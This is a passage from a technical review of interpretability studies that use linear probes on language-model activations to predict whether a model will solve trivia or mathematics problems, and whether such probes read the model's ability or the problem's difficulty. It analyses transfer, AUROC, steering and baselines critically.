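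On GSM8K, the trivia classifier's accuracy is between 0.500 and 0.503 for all six models. These figures must weight solved and unsolved problems equally. Llama 8B solves 13.3% of GSM8K, so a classifier that always predicted failure would have an ordinary accuracy of 0.867, and one that always predicted success would have 0.133. With equal weights, both would score 0.500. Most likely, nearly every word problem falls on the same side of the trivia classifier's threshold.

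A shift in scores between subjects is to be expected. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2025) plotted activations from seven datasets on a two-dimensional map. Questions from biology, mathematics and trivia formed separate clusters, and the difference between right and wrong answers was small compared with the distance between clusters. Moving from one cluster to another could therefore shift every score by a similar amount.

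P(IK) showed the same pattern. After training on trivia, it ranked arithmetic questions in nearly the right order but gave them the wrong probabilities. When Kadavath and colleagues added arithmetic to the training data, the AUROC on arithmetic rose only from 0.928 to 0.987, but the Brier score fell from 0.194 to 0.042. The Brier score is the average squared gap between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 or 0), so lower is better. On unfamiliar tasks, the trivia-trained predictor's probabilities were mostly too low, and on LAMBADA they were low for every question.

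Threshold shift can't explain the GSM8K result, however, because AUROC uses no threshold. There the order itself is poor.

### How far the angle between two directions limits transfer

The directions that Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues found are close to perpendicular for most pairs of datasets, with a cosine similarity near 0. Cosine similarity ranges from −1 for opposite directions to 1 for identical ones.

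Other work finds the same for correctness in general. *The Geometries of Truth* trained logistic regressions on Qwen 2.5 7B activations from the end of the model's answer, rather than from the question. The directions for most pairs of datasets had a cosine below 0.5, but those for TriviaQA and Natural Questions, another general-knowledge set, had a cosine above 0.7. *Correctness Is a Direction* (2026) compared directions from science questions, biology questions and questions about common misconceptions in five models. No pair had a cosine above 0.31, and most were between -0.17 and 0.17.

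A short calculation shows how such angles affect AUROC. Suppose the activations of solved and unsolved problems are normally distributed around two different means, with standard deviation σ in every direction. Let D be the distance between the means, and let d = D/σ. Let c be the cosine of the angle between the probe's direction and the line joining the means.

1. Along the probe, the average scores of the two groups differ by cD.
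2. Each single score varies around its group's average with standard deviation σ.
3. Draw one solved and one unsolved problem. The difference between their scores has mean cD and standard deviation σ√2, because the variances of independent draws add up.
4. AUROC is the probability that this difference is positive:

AUROC = Φ(cD / (σ√2)) = Φ(cd / √2)

Here Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity* (Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte, 2026) gives the general version, in which the noise may differ between directions. The product cd then becomes a signal-to-noise ratio, the gap between the two groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation of scores within each group.

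The table applies the formula to a weak signal (d = 0.75) and a strong one (d = 2).

| Cosine with the best direction | AUROC if d = 0.75 | AUROC if d = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.92 |
| 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.76 |
| 0.3 | 0.56 | 0.66 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

A probe at a cosine of 0.3 to the task's correctness direction scores 0.56 where an aligned probe would score 0.70. A perpendicular probe scores 0.50 however strong the signal is. We would therefore expect scores between 0.50 and 0.60 on GSM8K whether word problems had their own usable correctness direction, at a wide angle to the trivia direction, or had no such direction.

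The formula may also explain why results differ so much between arithmetic and word problems. A classifier trained and tested on the same dataset, with its threshold midway between the two groups, has a balanced accuracy of Φ(s/2), where s is the signal-to-noise ratio of its direction. Solving for s from the reported accuracies gives 0.8 to 0.9 for GSM8K in all six models and 1.9 to 3.5 for arithmetic, so the questions answered correctly and incorrectly are much further apart in arithmetic. A trivia direction that recovered half of the separation on both datasets would have a balanced accuracy of about 0.62 on GSM8K and between 0.75 and 0.89 on arithmetic.

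Qwen's trivia direction scores 0.601 on GSM8K and 0.837 on arithmetic. In both cases it achieves about 45% of the separation achieved by a direction trained on the dataset itself, so the weaker signal on GSM8K accounts for the whole difference. In the other five models, the signal is also weaker on word problems, but the trivia direction captures a smaller share of it too, between none and 34%, compared with 41 to 75% on arithmetic. These percentages are rough because they assume normally distributed scores with equal spread in both groups.

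The assumption that noise is equal in every direction also matters, and it is far from true of real activations. Two probes with weights (1, 3) and (1, −3) have a cosine of −0.8, so they look nearly opposite. But if the first component of the activations has a variance of 100 and the second a variance of 1, the first component dominates both probes' scores. The scores then have a correlation of +0.83, so the probes would rank questions in a similar order.

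Ying and colleagues therefore recommend the Mahalanobis cosine, which weights each component by how much the test data vary along it:

cos_Σ(u, v) = uᵀΣv / √(uᵀΣu · vᵀΣv)

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the test data. This is just the correlation between the two probes' scores on those data. They trained probes on 24 datasets and measured how well each kind of cosine predicted the transfer AUROC. The weighted version explained at least 93% of the variation in every condition. The ordinary cosine explained 44% for a set of truthfulness tasks in Llama 70B, and only 6% for a set of general language tasks. The result applies mainly to logistic regression. For difference-of-means probes, the weighted cosine explained 79%.

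A cosine near zero therefore doesn't by itself show that two directions are unrelated, and the measured transfer from trivia to mathematics is better evidence. It also isn't clear how close to zero the cosine of unrelated directions should be. Two random directions in the 3,584 dimensions of Qwen 2.5 7B typically have a cosine of about 0.02 in magnitude, so 0.17 would be a strong sign of overlap. If the activations effectively vary along only 100 dimensions, random cosines are about 0.1 in magnitude, and 0.17 would be unremarkable.

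### One mechanism or several?

Because the trivia direction fails on GSM8K, Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues suggest that factual recall and arithmetic reasoning may rely on "distinct internal verification mechanisms". Their own arithmetic results count against one version of this idea. If a model assessed facts in one way and calculations in another, the trivia direction should also fail on questions such as 531 times 955, but it does well on them. A division between one-step and multi-step questions would fit the results better than one between facts and mathematics.

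Transfer can also fail within mathematics. Lugoloobi and colleagues report that a probe trained on MATH had an AUROC of 0.504 on AIME, which is close to chance. A poor transfer score therefore does not by itself show a boundary between facts and mathematics.

Azizian and colleagues make the strongest case for separate representations. Their probes transferred among three sets of general-knowledge questions, but not between the other datasets and GSM8K or SVAMP, a set of simple arithmetic word problems. They then tried to recover a common signal. A probe trained on six datasets did clearly worse on the seventh than a probe trained on the seventh itself. So did the best weighted sum of six probes, each trained on one of the other datasets, even with weights fitted on the seventh. A larger non-linear predictor, which could choose among 16 small networks for each question, did no better than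 a linear probe with the same training data. They conclude that models have several geometries of truth that can't be reconciled.

In that study, the cosine between two probes had a correlation of 0.59 with the loss in transfer, which leaves about two thirds of the variation unexplained. Because the probes read the end of the answer, they may also partly detect signs of error in the finished text. Those signs could well differ between a birth year and a page of mathematical working, even if the model represented its chance of success in the same way for both before answering.

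Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* that a probe trained on one kind of true and false statement may fail on another even when a more general direction exists, because training found a direction specific to the first kind. In Llama 3.3 70B, probes trained on definitions, empirical facts, logic, fiction or ethics transferred well to one another but failed on sycophantic lies, in which the model gives up its own answer to agree with the user (AUROC about 0.55). A single probe trained on all the kinds of statement together did well on each.

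The objection is sound, but success with joint training is weaker evidence for a shared representation than it may seem. Suppose the correctness directions for trivia and word problems are perpendicular. Their sum has a cosine of 0.71 with each. By the formula above, with d = 0.75, a probe along that sum scores 0.65 on both tasks, not far below the 0.70 of two separate probes. Similarly, Azizian and colleagues found that training on all seven datasets at once worked about as well as adding up the seven separate probes. They take this as a sign that the directions don't overlap.

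Testing on a kind of question absent from training avoids the problem, but the results of such tests conflict. In *The Geometries of Truth*, training probes on a mixture of other tasks didn't help enough. For P(IK), adding arithmetic, LAMBADA and Python to the trivia training data raised the score on unseen GSM8K problems from 0.624 to 0.752. Retraining the whole model may have created a general signal that the original activations lacked. Or arithmetic and code may be similar enough to word problems to supply the missing part of the direction, in which case the choice of training tasks matters most.

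The word "mechanism" also implies that the model uses the signal, which only an intervention on the activations could show. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* tests this for statements by adding truth directions to the model's activations while it answers. Directions specific to one kind of statement raised the model's confidence in correct answers relative to incorrect ones, while the general direction made performance slightly worse. For statements, then, the model seems to use something closer to the specific directions than to the general one. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues did not intervene on the trivia direction, so their results can't show whether a model uses it to answer trivia or mathematics questions.

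## Do probes trained on mathematics succeed?

Probes trained on mathematics succeed moderately. In most of the models tested, a linear probe trained on GSM8K reaches an AUROC of about 0.7 to 0.8 on held-out GSM8K problems, and a probe trained on MATH reaches about 0.84 on MATH. The activations for word problems therefore contain a usable linear signal, which the trivia direction mostly does not capture.

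### Directions trained on GSM8K

Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues also trained their difference-of-means probe on GSM8K and tested it on the held-out fifth of the dataset. Its accuracy was 0.654 to 0.671 across the six models, compared with 0.500 to 0.503 when the direction and threshold were learned from trivia questions. On one-step arithmetic, a classifier trained on the same kind of question reached 0.830 to 0.961.

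These accuracies, like the trivia classifier's, almost certainly give solved and unsolved problems equal weight, so the fair comparison is with 0.500. With ordinary accuracy, always predicting failure would score 89.3% for Mistral, which solves only 10.7% of GSM8K without written working. The share of problems solved ranges from 10.7% to 44.3% across the models, yet the six accuracies lie within 0.017 of one another, which would be unlikely for ordinary accuracies.

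Suppose Mistral's classifier, which scores 0.659, is equally accurate on the problems Mistral solves and the problems it gets wrong. Out of 1,000 problems, Mistral solves 107, and the classifier correctly identifies about 71 of them. It also predicts success on about 305 of the 893 that Mistral gets wrong. So about 19% of its predictions of success are right, compared with a base rate of 10.7%.

Lugoloobi and colleagues report that Moreno Cencerrado's group found an AUROC of about 0.6 to 0.7 on GSM8K. The group's balanced accuracies of 0.654 and 0.671 correspond to slightly higher AUROCs, 0.71 and 0.73, if probe scores are normally distributed with equal spread for correctly and incorrectly answered questions.

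The GSM8K direction may predict better than these results suggest, because the group read it at the layer that worked best for trivia, which for Llama 70B worked badly for mathematics. The experiment also lacks a text baseline trained on mathematics. The group trained its assessors only on trivia, so the results don't show whether a predictor trained on GSM8K questions would do as well without using activations.

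### Logistic probes and written working

Lugoloobi and colleagues trained their probes on mathematics and let the models write out their working. Their main tests under ordinary decoding used two models specialised in mathematics, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B and Qwen2.5-Math-7B, and a small general model, Qwen2.5-1.5B. The mathematics models could write up to 3,000 tokens per answer.

The group divided each dataset into training, validation and test sets. MATH had 6,000, 1,500 and 5,000 problems in these sets, and GSM8K had 4,784, 1,195 and 1,319. For AIME, the group trained the probes on 598 problems from the 1983 to 2024 contests, used another 149 for validation, and tested on the 30 problems from 2025.

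For the 7B model, the search over layers, template positions and penalties covered more than a thousand candidate probes on each dataset. The best of so many will look good partly by luck, so the group ran only the winner on the test problems, once. The AIME probe's score fell from 0.867 on validation to 0.679 on the test, though the test problems came from a different year, which may also have contributed. The MATH probe's score fell from 0.891 to 0.846, and the GSM8K probe's score did not fall.

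The probes chosen for the 7B model on MATH, AMC and GSM8K used activations from layers 20 to 22 of 28. All three used the fifth token from the end, which is the marker that closes the user's turn in Qwen's template. The validation score tended to keep rising with depth on MATH, unlike on trivia.

The table gives the test AUROCs for the two mathematics models. The last column is the mean of the other three.

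| Model and label | Predictor | MATH | GSM8K | AIME 2025 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math-1.5B, greedy | Linear probe | 0.837 | 0.762 | 0.911 | 0.84 |
| | TF-IDF | 0.762 | 0.581 | 0.589 | 0.64 |
| | Question length | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.83 | 0.73 |
| Math-1.5B, Maj@5 | Linear probe | 0.838 | 0.717 | 0.712 | 0.76 |
| | TF-IDF | 0.771 | 0.582 | 0.529 | 0.63 |
| | Question length | 0.70 | 0.62 | 0.66 | 0.66 |
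| Math-7B, greedy | Linear probe | 0.827 | 0.778 | 0.753 | 0.79 |
| | TF-IDF | 0.760 | 0.537 | 0.741 | 0.68 |
| | Question length | 0.70 | 0.62 | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| Math-7B, Maj@5 | Linear probe | 0.845 | 0.784 | 0.765 | 0.80 |
| | TF-IDF | 0.761 | 0.568 | 0.840 | 0.72 |
| | Question length | 0.68 | 0.59 | 0.72 | 0.66 |

### Thirty problems with a third of the weight

The mean gives the 30 AIME problems as much weight as the 5,000 MATH problems. Under greedy decoding, Math-1.5B solves only two of the 30, so the AUROC depends on just 56 pairs of one solved and one unsolved problem. The probe ranked 51 of those pairs correctly, which gives the AUROC of 0.911. The standard error is roughly 0.14, compared with about 0.02 for the GSM8K scores.

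Lugoloobi and colleagues conclude that greedy success is generally easier to predict than Maj@5, based on mean scores of 0.84 and 0.76 for Math-1.5B. They suggest that a single repeatable answer gives a less noisy label. But about four fifths of that gap comes from AIME. The two scores are nearly equal on MATH (0.837 and 0.838), and greedy success leads by 0.045 on GSM8K. For the 7B model, Maj@5 is slightly easier to predict on all three datasets. The explanation may still be right, but these results give it little support.

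The GSM8K scores also differ between the paper's tables. For Math-1.5B, the score is 0.717 in one table and 0.758 in another, apparently for the same Maj@5 probe and test problems, so a difference of a few hundredths between two GSM8K results is weak evidence of a real difference.

### Text baselines

On MATH, TF-IDF, which uses only the words of the question, scores 0.76 to 0.77, and the probe scores just 0.07 to 0.08 higher. MATH covers several branches of mathematics at several levels, so a question's words indicate what kind of problem it is. GSM8K problems are all everyday stories with small numbers, and TF-IDF scores 0.54 to 0.58 on them. Question length does better, at 0.59 to 0.66, but the probe beats it by 0.10 to 0.19. The probe scores lower on GSM8K than on MATH, but its lead over simple text features is larger.

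On AIME, TF-IDF beats the probe for the 7B model under Maj@5, by 0.840 to 0.765. The test set has only three solved problems, so that difference could easily be due to chance.

These are weak baselines. Lugoloobi and colleagues did not test an assessor built on a modern text embedding or ask the models to state their confidence. On trivia, an embedding-based assessor trained on the same questions as the difference-of-means probe usually beat it. A similar assessor trained on MATH might close a gap of 0.07.

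Question length beats the linear probe in only one published average, by 0.73 to 0.68, for the general model Qwen2.5-1.5B under greedy decoding. That result is doubtful for two reasons. The model solves none of the AIME 2025 problems under greedy decoding, so AUROC, which compares solved problems with unsolved ones, is undefined on that test set, and the paper doesn't explain how it formed the average. The length figure may also belong to another model. The published average for length on Math-1.5B under greedy decoding is 0.61, but the three scores behind it (0.70, 0.83 and 0.66) average 0.73. The other published averages for these two mathematics models match their components to within rounding. The 0.61 and the 0.73 appear to have been swapped, in which case the probe beats length for Qwen2.5-1.5B too.

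With Maj@5 labels, the probe on the same small model has a mean score of 0.85, the highest for any model under ordinary decoding. That mean includes an AIME score of 0.931, but the model solved only one AIME problem, which the probe ranked above 27 of the 29 unsolved ones. The mean for MATH and GSM8K alone is 0.80.

The success rate over 50 sampled answers is a finer measure than right or wrong. On the AMC problems, linear probes on both mathematics models predict this rate with a rank correlation of 0.64, compared with 0.47 for TF-IDF and 0.27 for length. The same activations predict how difficult the problems are for humans even more accurately, so it is unclear what the probe is measuring.

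Coding results are similar. On LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, the group's probes score 0.91 and 0.90 for two Qwen coding models, compared with 0.86 and 0.84 for TF-IDF. The probes score 0.67 to 0.81 for DeepSeek and GPT-OSS-20B. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) reports 0.881 for a linear probe at the last prompt token, compared with 0.657 for prompt length.

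### Is a straight line enough?

Lugoloobi and colleagues repeated the search with a small neural network in place of logistic regression. For the two mathematics models with Maj@5 labels, the network's scores are within 0.004 of the linear probe's on MATH and 0.014 to 0.025 lower on GSM8K. The greedy results don't help compare the two kinds of probe, because the paper reports identical scores for both, to three decimals, in five of six cases, probably through a copying error.

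If the signal for ordinary decoding were mostly non-linear, the neural network should have outperformed the linear probe, but six thousand MATH problems may be too few for it to show an advantage. *Context-Answer Metamodels* (He and Jiralerspong, 2026) compares linear and non-linear predictors that read a model's activations before it answers. They predict the average activation over the coming answer, not its correctness, and the paper does not study mathematics. The linear predictor did better with few training prompts, but the non-linear ones overtook it as the training set grew. At 500,000 prompts, with the final prompt token as the only input, the linear predictor explained 78% of the variation in that average activation and the neural network 84%.

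### Transfer between mathematics datasets

Lugoloobi and colleagues tested every probe on all three datasets, so their results also show whether a direction learned from one kind of mathematics works on another.

| Model | Tested on MATH: MATH probe | Tested on MATH: GSM8K probe | Tested on GSM8K: GSM8K probe | Tested on GSM8K: MATH probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.844 | 0.796 | 0.762 | 0.727 |
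| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0.841 | 0.760 | 0.758 | 0.730 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.846 | 0.794 | 0.767 | 0.720 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0.739 | 0.589 | 0.640 | 0.515 |

For the three ordinary Qwen models, training the probe on a different dataset from the one it is tested on lowers its score by 0.03 to 0.08. In terms of the distance between solved and unsolved problems, the direction learned from the other dataset achieves 71 to 88% of the separation that the test dataset's own direction does. In Moreno Cencerrado's six models, a direction learned from trivia achieved 0 to 45% of the separation that GSM8K's own direction did. The probes and labels differ, so the two ranges aren't strictly comparable, but the gap between them is wide. School word problems and competition mathematics appear to share much of their correctness direction in the Qwen models.

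For DeepSeek's reasoning model, however, the MATH probe scores only 0.515 on GSM8K, while a probe trained on GSM8K scores 0.640. GSM8K has over a thousand test problems, so this is better evidence that transfer can fail within mathematics than any AIME result. For instance, the score of 0.504 for transfer from MATH to AIME comes from GPT-OSS-20B at medium reasoning effort, which solved all but five of the 30 problems. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the MATH probe scored 0.901 on AIME, well above the 0.679 of the probe trained on older AIME problems.

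*Knowing When to Quit* (2026) found that probes trained on GSM8K transferred well to OlympiadBench, a set of olympiad-level problems, and vice versa. These probes are small neural networks that help decide when a model should give up partway through its reasoning, so they can use some of its working.

### Why the two studies give different numbers

Probes scored 0.50 to 0.60 on mathematical word problems in one study and averaged 0.76 to 0.84 in the other. These results may not disagree, because the studies differ in almost every choice that could affect the result.

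| | Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues | Lugoloobi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Probe | Difference of means | Logistic regression with a tuned penalty |
| Training questions | TriviaQA in the main test, GSM8K in a second | The mathematics dataset being tested |
| Written working | None | Up to 3,000 tokens for the mathematics models |
| Label | Greedy answer | Greedy answer or Maj@5 |
| Models | Six, mostly general, 7 to 70 billion parameters | Mostly mathematics or reasoning models, 1.5 to 20 billion parameters |
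| GSM8K problems solved | 11 to 44% | 69 to 95% |
| Layer | Best on TriviaQA | Best on validation problems from the same dataset |
| Position | End of the prompt | Best of the last few template tokens |

Lugoloobi and colleagues attribute their better results to training a supervised classifier rather than using what they call unsupervised directions. But the difference of means is also supervised, since computing it requires labels showing which questions the model got right.

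In Moreno Cencerrado's experiment, changing only the training set, from trivia to GSM8K, raises the AUROC on GSM8K from between 0.50 and 0.60 to an estimated 0.71 to 0.73. This is close to the 0.72 to 0.78 that logistic probes reach on GSM8K for the two mathematics models. Much of the remaining gap between the headline figures comes from averaging GSM8K with MATH, where the scores are higher.

Both groups also tested Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct, so their results can be compared on the same model. On GSM8K, the direction trained on trivia scores 0.601, the direction trained on GSM8K scores about 0.71 by the normal approximation, and the logistic probe scores 0.777. The change in training questions accounts for the first increase, of about 0.11. The second increase, of about 0.07, combines the change of probe with changes in answer format, layer and token position, and part of it may be error in the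 approximation.

Of these, written working could matter most, because it changes what the probe has to predict. Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, measured its effect on two of the models in Moreno Cencerrado's set. Llama 3.1 8B solved 9% of GSM8K when it had to answer directly and 85% with written working. Qwen 2.5 7B went from 20% to 90%. The label therefore changes with the answer format for at least 70% of the problems. A probe for direct answers has to find the few problems simple enough to solve without working. It isn't obvious whether that is easier than finding the few that the model still gets wrong with working, as a probe for worked answers must.

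The type of probe could matter as well. Logistic regression can cancel noise that the difference of means leaves in, and with a signal as weak as the one on GSM8K, that could improve the result by several hundredths. The type of probe may also interact with the search over token positions. In *On Reasoning Correctness Directions*, Nwadike, Zuhri and colleagues (2026) built both kinds of direction from the activations of a tiny transformer as it worked on a number puzzle it was trained to solve. The difference-of-means directions changed less between token positions than the logistic ones did. If that holds in large models before they answer, searching over positions would help a logistic probe more than a difference of means, and the gains from the two changes couldn't simply be added.

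The choice of model alone can produce a gap of this size. Using the same probing method, Lugoloobi and colleagues found a GSM8K score of 0.666 for the base version of Qwen2.5-7B, which has had no training to follow instructions, and 0.777 for the instruction-trained version. Two studies that used different models could therefore differ by 0.11 even if their probes were the same.

Separating the effect of the probe type from that of the answer format would require four scores from one model, with each type of probe trained once on direct answers and once on worked answers. All four would need the same search over layers and positions. Neither group reports this comparison.

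## Does the probe read the model's ability or the problem's difficulty?

On mathematics, the probe seems to mostly measure the problem's difficulty. Models fail hard problems more often than easy ones, so a probe that measured only difficulty would predict success without any information about the model. Tests that separate ability from difficulty have found model-specific information on factual questions, but so far not on mathematics.

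### Item response theory

Item response theory, a method from educational testing, gives each test-taker an ability and each question a difficulty, and estimates both from a record of who answered what correctly. In its simplest form:

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(ability − difficulty)))

A test-taker with ability 1 has a 73% chance of correctly answering a question of difficulty 0, a 50% chance at difficulty 1, and a 27% chance at difficulty 2.

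For a single model, ability is constant, so ranking questions from easiest to hardest also ranks them by the model's chance of success. Suppose that half the questions in a test are easy (difficulty 0), half are hard (difficulty 2), and the model has ability 1. A solved question is easy with probability 0.73, and an unsolved one is hard with probability 0.73. If we pair each solved question with each unsolved one, a probe that reads only difficulty ranks 53% of the pairs correctly and ties on another 39%. Counting each tie as half gives an AUROC of 0.73, about what probes trained on GSM8K achieve.

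This formula gives each question one difficulty, so it implies that the same questions are hard for every model. A model can depart from the formula if it is unusually good at geometry, for example, or saw a problem during training. Only a predictor with information about that model could foresee these exceptions, so self-knowledge would have to be information about them.

### Difficulty for students and for other models

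Lugoloobi and Russell (2025), in *LLMs Encode How Difficult Problems Are*, trained linear probes to predict difficulty scores from the activations of 60 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. They used 500 problems from each subset of Easy2Hard-Bench, which provides the scores, and tested the probes with five-fold cross-validation. The best rank correlation was 0.88 on AMC, where the scores come from students' results, and 0.58 on GSM8K, where they come from other language models' results on a public leaderboard.

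Lugoloobi and Russell conclude that models encode difficulty for humans better than difficulty for language models. But the two subsets also differ in content, and GSM8K problems vary less in difficulty, so a probe has less variation to predict. The results on a third subset, programming problems from the contest site Codeforces, suggest that content matters. The Codeforces difficulty scores also come from human results, yet the correlations range from 0.52 to 0.81. For one small model, Qwen3-4B-Base, the correlation is 0.585 on Codeforces and 0.540 on GSM8K.

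Every model reaches a correlation of at least 0.82 on AMC, even those with half a billion parameters, which presumably solve few of the problems. Under the trend that Lugoloobi and Russell fitted, a model with ten times as many parameters closes only about a tenth of the remaining gap to a perfect correlation. A model can apparently represent how hard students find a competition problem without being able to solve it, so a strong difficulty signal is weak evidence of the model's own ability.

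### Two labels on the same problems

Lugoloobi and colleagues removed the difference in content by training probes for both labels on the same 640 AMC problems. They tested the probes on another 2,975. The table gives rank correlations for two Qwen mathematics models and for GPT-OSS-20B at three levels of reasoning effort.

| Label | Linear probe | TF-IDF | Question length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human difficulty | 0.83 to 0.87 | 0.72 to 0.74 | 0.15 |
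| The model's own success rate | 0.40 to 0.64 | 0.25 to 0.47 | 0.19 to 0.30 |

For every model, a problem's difficulty for humans is easier to predict from the activations than whether the model will answer correctly. Human difficulty is also much easier to predict from word counts alone (TF-IDF), so part of the gap comes from the labels rather than from what the models represent.

Success rates are harder to predict than human difficulty for two statistical reasons. The GPT-OSS rates contain sampling noise, and problems that a model always solves are tied, so no predictor can recover an order among them. At its highest effort, GPT-OSS solves 84% of AMC problems by majority vote. If a model always solved that share and never solved the rest, a predictor without ties could reach a rank correlation of at most 0.64. Noise matters much less for the Qwen models because their samples are larger,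 but the probe still scores only 0.64 for success, against 0.85 and 0.87 for human difficulty.

The success probe does more than reproduce human difficulty scores. Its predictions for GPT-OSS correlated with those scores at about 0.65 at low reasoning effort and about 0.45 at high effort. At every effort level, it also predicted failures under Maj@5 better than the human scores did, with AUROCs of 0.69 to 0.79. The probe had some advantage in this comparison because it was trained on the model's own results.

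A predictor can forecast a model's success better than human difficulty does without using information specific to that model. Some problems may be easy for students but hard for nearly all language models, and the probe could be detecting that shared difficulty. Lugoloobi and colleagues call the difficulty they found model-specific, but their comparison shows only that it differs from human difficulty.

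### Interventions on attention heads

Lee, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Difficulty Perception Mechanism of Large Language Models*, looked for the parts of a network that produce the difficulty signal. They trained a linear probe on the last layer's activation at the final prompt token, using DeepMath, a set of olympiad-style problems whose difficulty labels they treat as human judgments. The rank correlation between the probe's predictions and the labels was 0.85 for Qwen 2.5 7B, 0.82 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.87 for a 7B reasoning model from DeepSeek.

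Much of that correlation depends on the dataset. When the group applied the same probes to 500 MATH problems, which have five difficulty levels, the correlations fell to 0.47, 0.41 and 0.25. In a separate check, the group controlled for topic, prompt length and the model's uncertainty about its first output token. The remaining correlation with difficulty was 0.10 for Qwen, 0.29 for Llama and 0.43 for DeepSeek. Most of what the Qwen probe measures therefore overlaps with those three factors. However, controlling for uncertainty may remove too much, since the problem's difficulty could be what makes the model uncertain.

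Each attention layer has several heads that work in parallel. Lee and colleagues measured how far the output of each last-layer head points along the probe's difficulty direction, and compared easy problems with hard ones. From this comparison, they identified four "easy" heads and four "hard" heads in Qwen. They multiplied the output of the "easy" heads by 0.1 and that of the "hard" heads by 2. On problems labelled 3, this raised the probe's average estimate from 2.7 to 3.8, while the reverse intervention lowered it to 1.6.

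This result is nearly circular because the group chose the heads for their contribution to the probe's score, so changing them was almost bound to change the score. A revised version of the paper adds better controls by measuring the effect with a new probe trained on separate problems, and by comparing the chosen heads with random heads and with heads of similar activation size. The table shows how far each intervention moved the estimated difficulty.

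| Model and intended effect | Chosen heads | Heads of similar size | Random heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, easier | −0.135 | −0.158 | −0.370 |
| Qwen, harder | −0.045 | +0.064 | −0.139 |
| DeepSeek, easier | −0.653 | +0.537 | −0.073 |
| DeepSeek, harder | +0.379 | +0.833 | +0.039 |
| Llama, easier | −0.273 | −0.056 | +0.010 |
| Llama, harder | +0.003 | −0.030 | −0.082 |

Of the six interventions, only the two that lowered estimated difficulty in DeepSeek and Llama clearly worked as intended and beat both controls. In Qwen, intervening on random heads lowered the estimate more than intervening on the chosen heads did, and the attempt to raise the estimate lowered it slightly. Lee and colleagues' statement that the controls had much weaker or opposite effects is true of only some rows of their table.

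The interventions also changed the length of the models' answers, but not in a consistent direction. Compared with no intervention, the "easier" setting shortened Qwen's answers by 108 tokens on average, and the "harder" setting lengthened Llama's by 267. In DeepSeek, both settings produced shorter answers than the control with heads of similar size. The heads evidently affect the output, but these results don't show that they do this by representing difficulty.

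### Steering and reinforcement learning

Lugoloobi and Russell intervened on the difficulty direction by adding multiples of the AMC probe's weights to Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's activations while the model answered 500 MATH problems. Steering towards "easy" raised accuracy on problems of every predicted difficulty. Steering towards "hard" lowered accuracy on medium and hard problems, except that a mild setting raised it on hard problems.

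Steering towards "easy" also made the model write shorter answers and more Python code. In one example, the unsteered model repeats a single word until it reaches the token limit, while the steered model writes code and gives the correct answer. Much of the gain may therefore come from preventing such repetition, which need not depend on how the model represents difficulty.

Adding this vector changes the model's behavior, but that doesn't show that the model normally uses the direction to judge difficulty, because a vector large enough to change an answer can disturb many computations at once. The experiment also covers only one model and has no comparison with random vectors of the same length. A stronger test would remove the natural variation along the direction, or replace a hard problem's value on it with an easy problem's, and check whether equal changes along other directions have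 less effect. Even a positive result would show only that the model uses an estimate of difficulty, which might contain no information about its own ability.

Lugoloobi and Russell also tracked the difficulty signal while training the same model with reinforcement learning that rewarded correct final answers. The model's accuracy on the 500 MATH problems rose from 64.7% to 76.2% by step 43 of 67. They trained new probes after every step. The AMC probe held steady or improved, while the GSM8K probe lost up to half its score in the early and middle layers. Accuracy tended to be higher at steps where the AMC probe was unusually strong for that stage of training, but the relation was weakly negative for the GSM8K probe.

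These correlations come from one training run, in which models from neighbouring steps are almost identical, so they provide much less independent evidence than the number of steps suggests. The researchers also did not probe for the model's own success rate. The GSM8K scores describe which problems were hard for earlier language models, and they could plausibly become less relevant to a model learning to solve harder problems. The experiment does not show whether training changed what, if anything, the model represents about its own ability.

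### Could the probe be reading the expected length of the answer?

Longer solutions contain more steps that can go wrong. If each step independently has a 98% chance of being right, a 10-step solution succeeds 82% of the time and a 40-step solution 45%. A long answer may also reach the token limit and count as a failure. On AMC, Lugoloobi and colleagues found that GPT-OSS wrote more on problems that students find hard, and that its longer answers were less often correct. A probe that predicted answer length would therefore also predict success to some extent.

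Linear probes can partly predict the length of a model's answer from the prompt alone. Merzouk, Carpov and colleagues (2026), in *How Much is Left?*, trained probes at the last prompt token to predict how many tokens three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters would write. For Llama 3.1 8B on GSM8K, the probe's average error was 42 tokens, compared with 59 for always predicting the median length. Simple text features, such as prompt length and TF-IDF, achieved about half of that improvement. Across the five datasets of ordinary questions, the probe's error was between 57% and 88% of the median baseline's.

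The group also sampled ten answers to each GSM8K problem and found that length varied by about 35 tokens between answers to the same problem, which limits how accurately any question-only predictor can estimate length. The probe achieved 69% of the improvement over the baseline that this limit allows. These results exclude answers that ran past 1,024 tokens, about 15% of those on MATH. Many of those were probably failures, so the experiment leaves out the cases where length would matter most for predicting success.

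Merzouk and colleagues also changed the length of Llama's answers by adding the length direction at one layer. The average GSM8K answer went from 227 tokens to as few as 155 or as many as 283. But they did not test random directions or measure accuracy, so the experiment doesn't show whether moving an activation towards "long" also makes the answer more likely to be wrong.

Neither group compared a length probe with a success probe on the same problems. The direct-answering experiment by Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues is a partial test, because its answers were bare numbers that hardly varied in length. A direction trained on GSM8K still predicted success well above chance, and the length of the written answer can't explain that. The number of steps a problem needs could explain it, but that is one form of difficulty.

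### Which comparisons isolate knowledge of a particular model?

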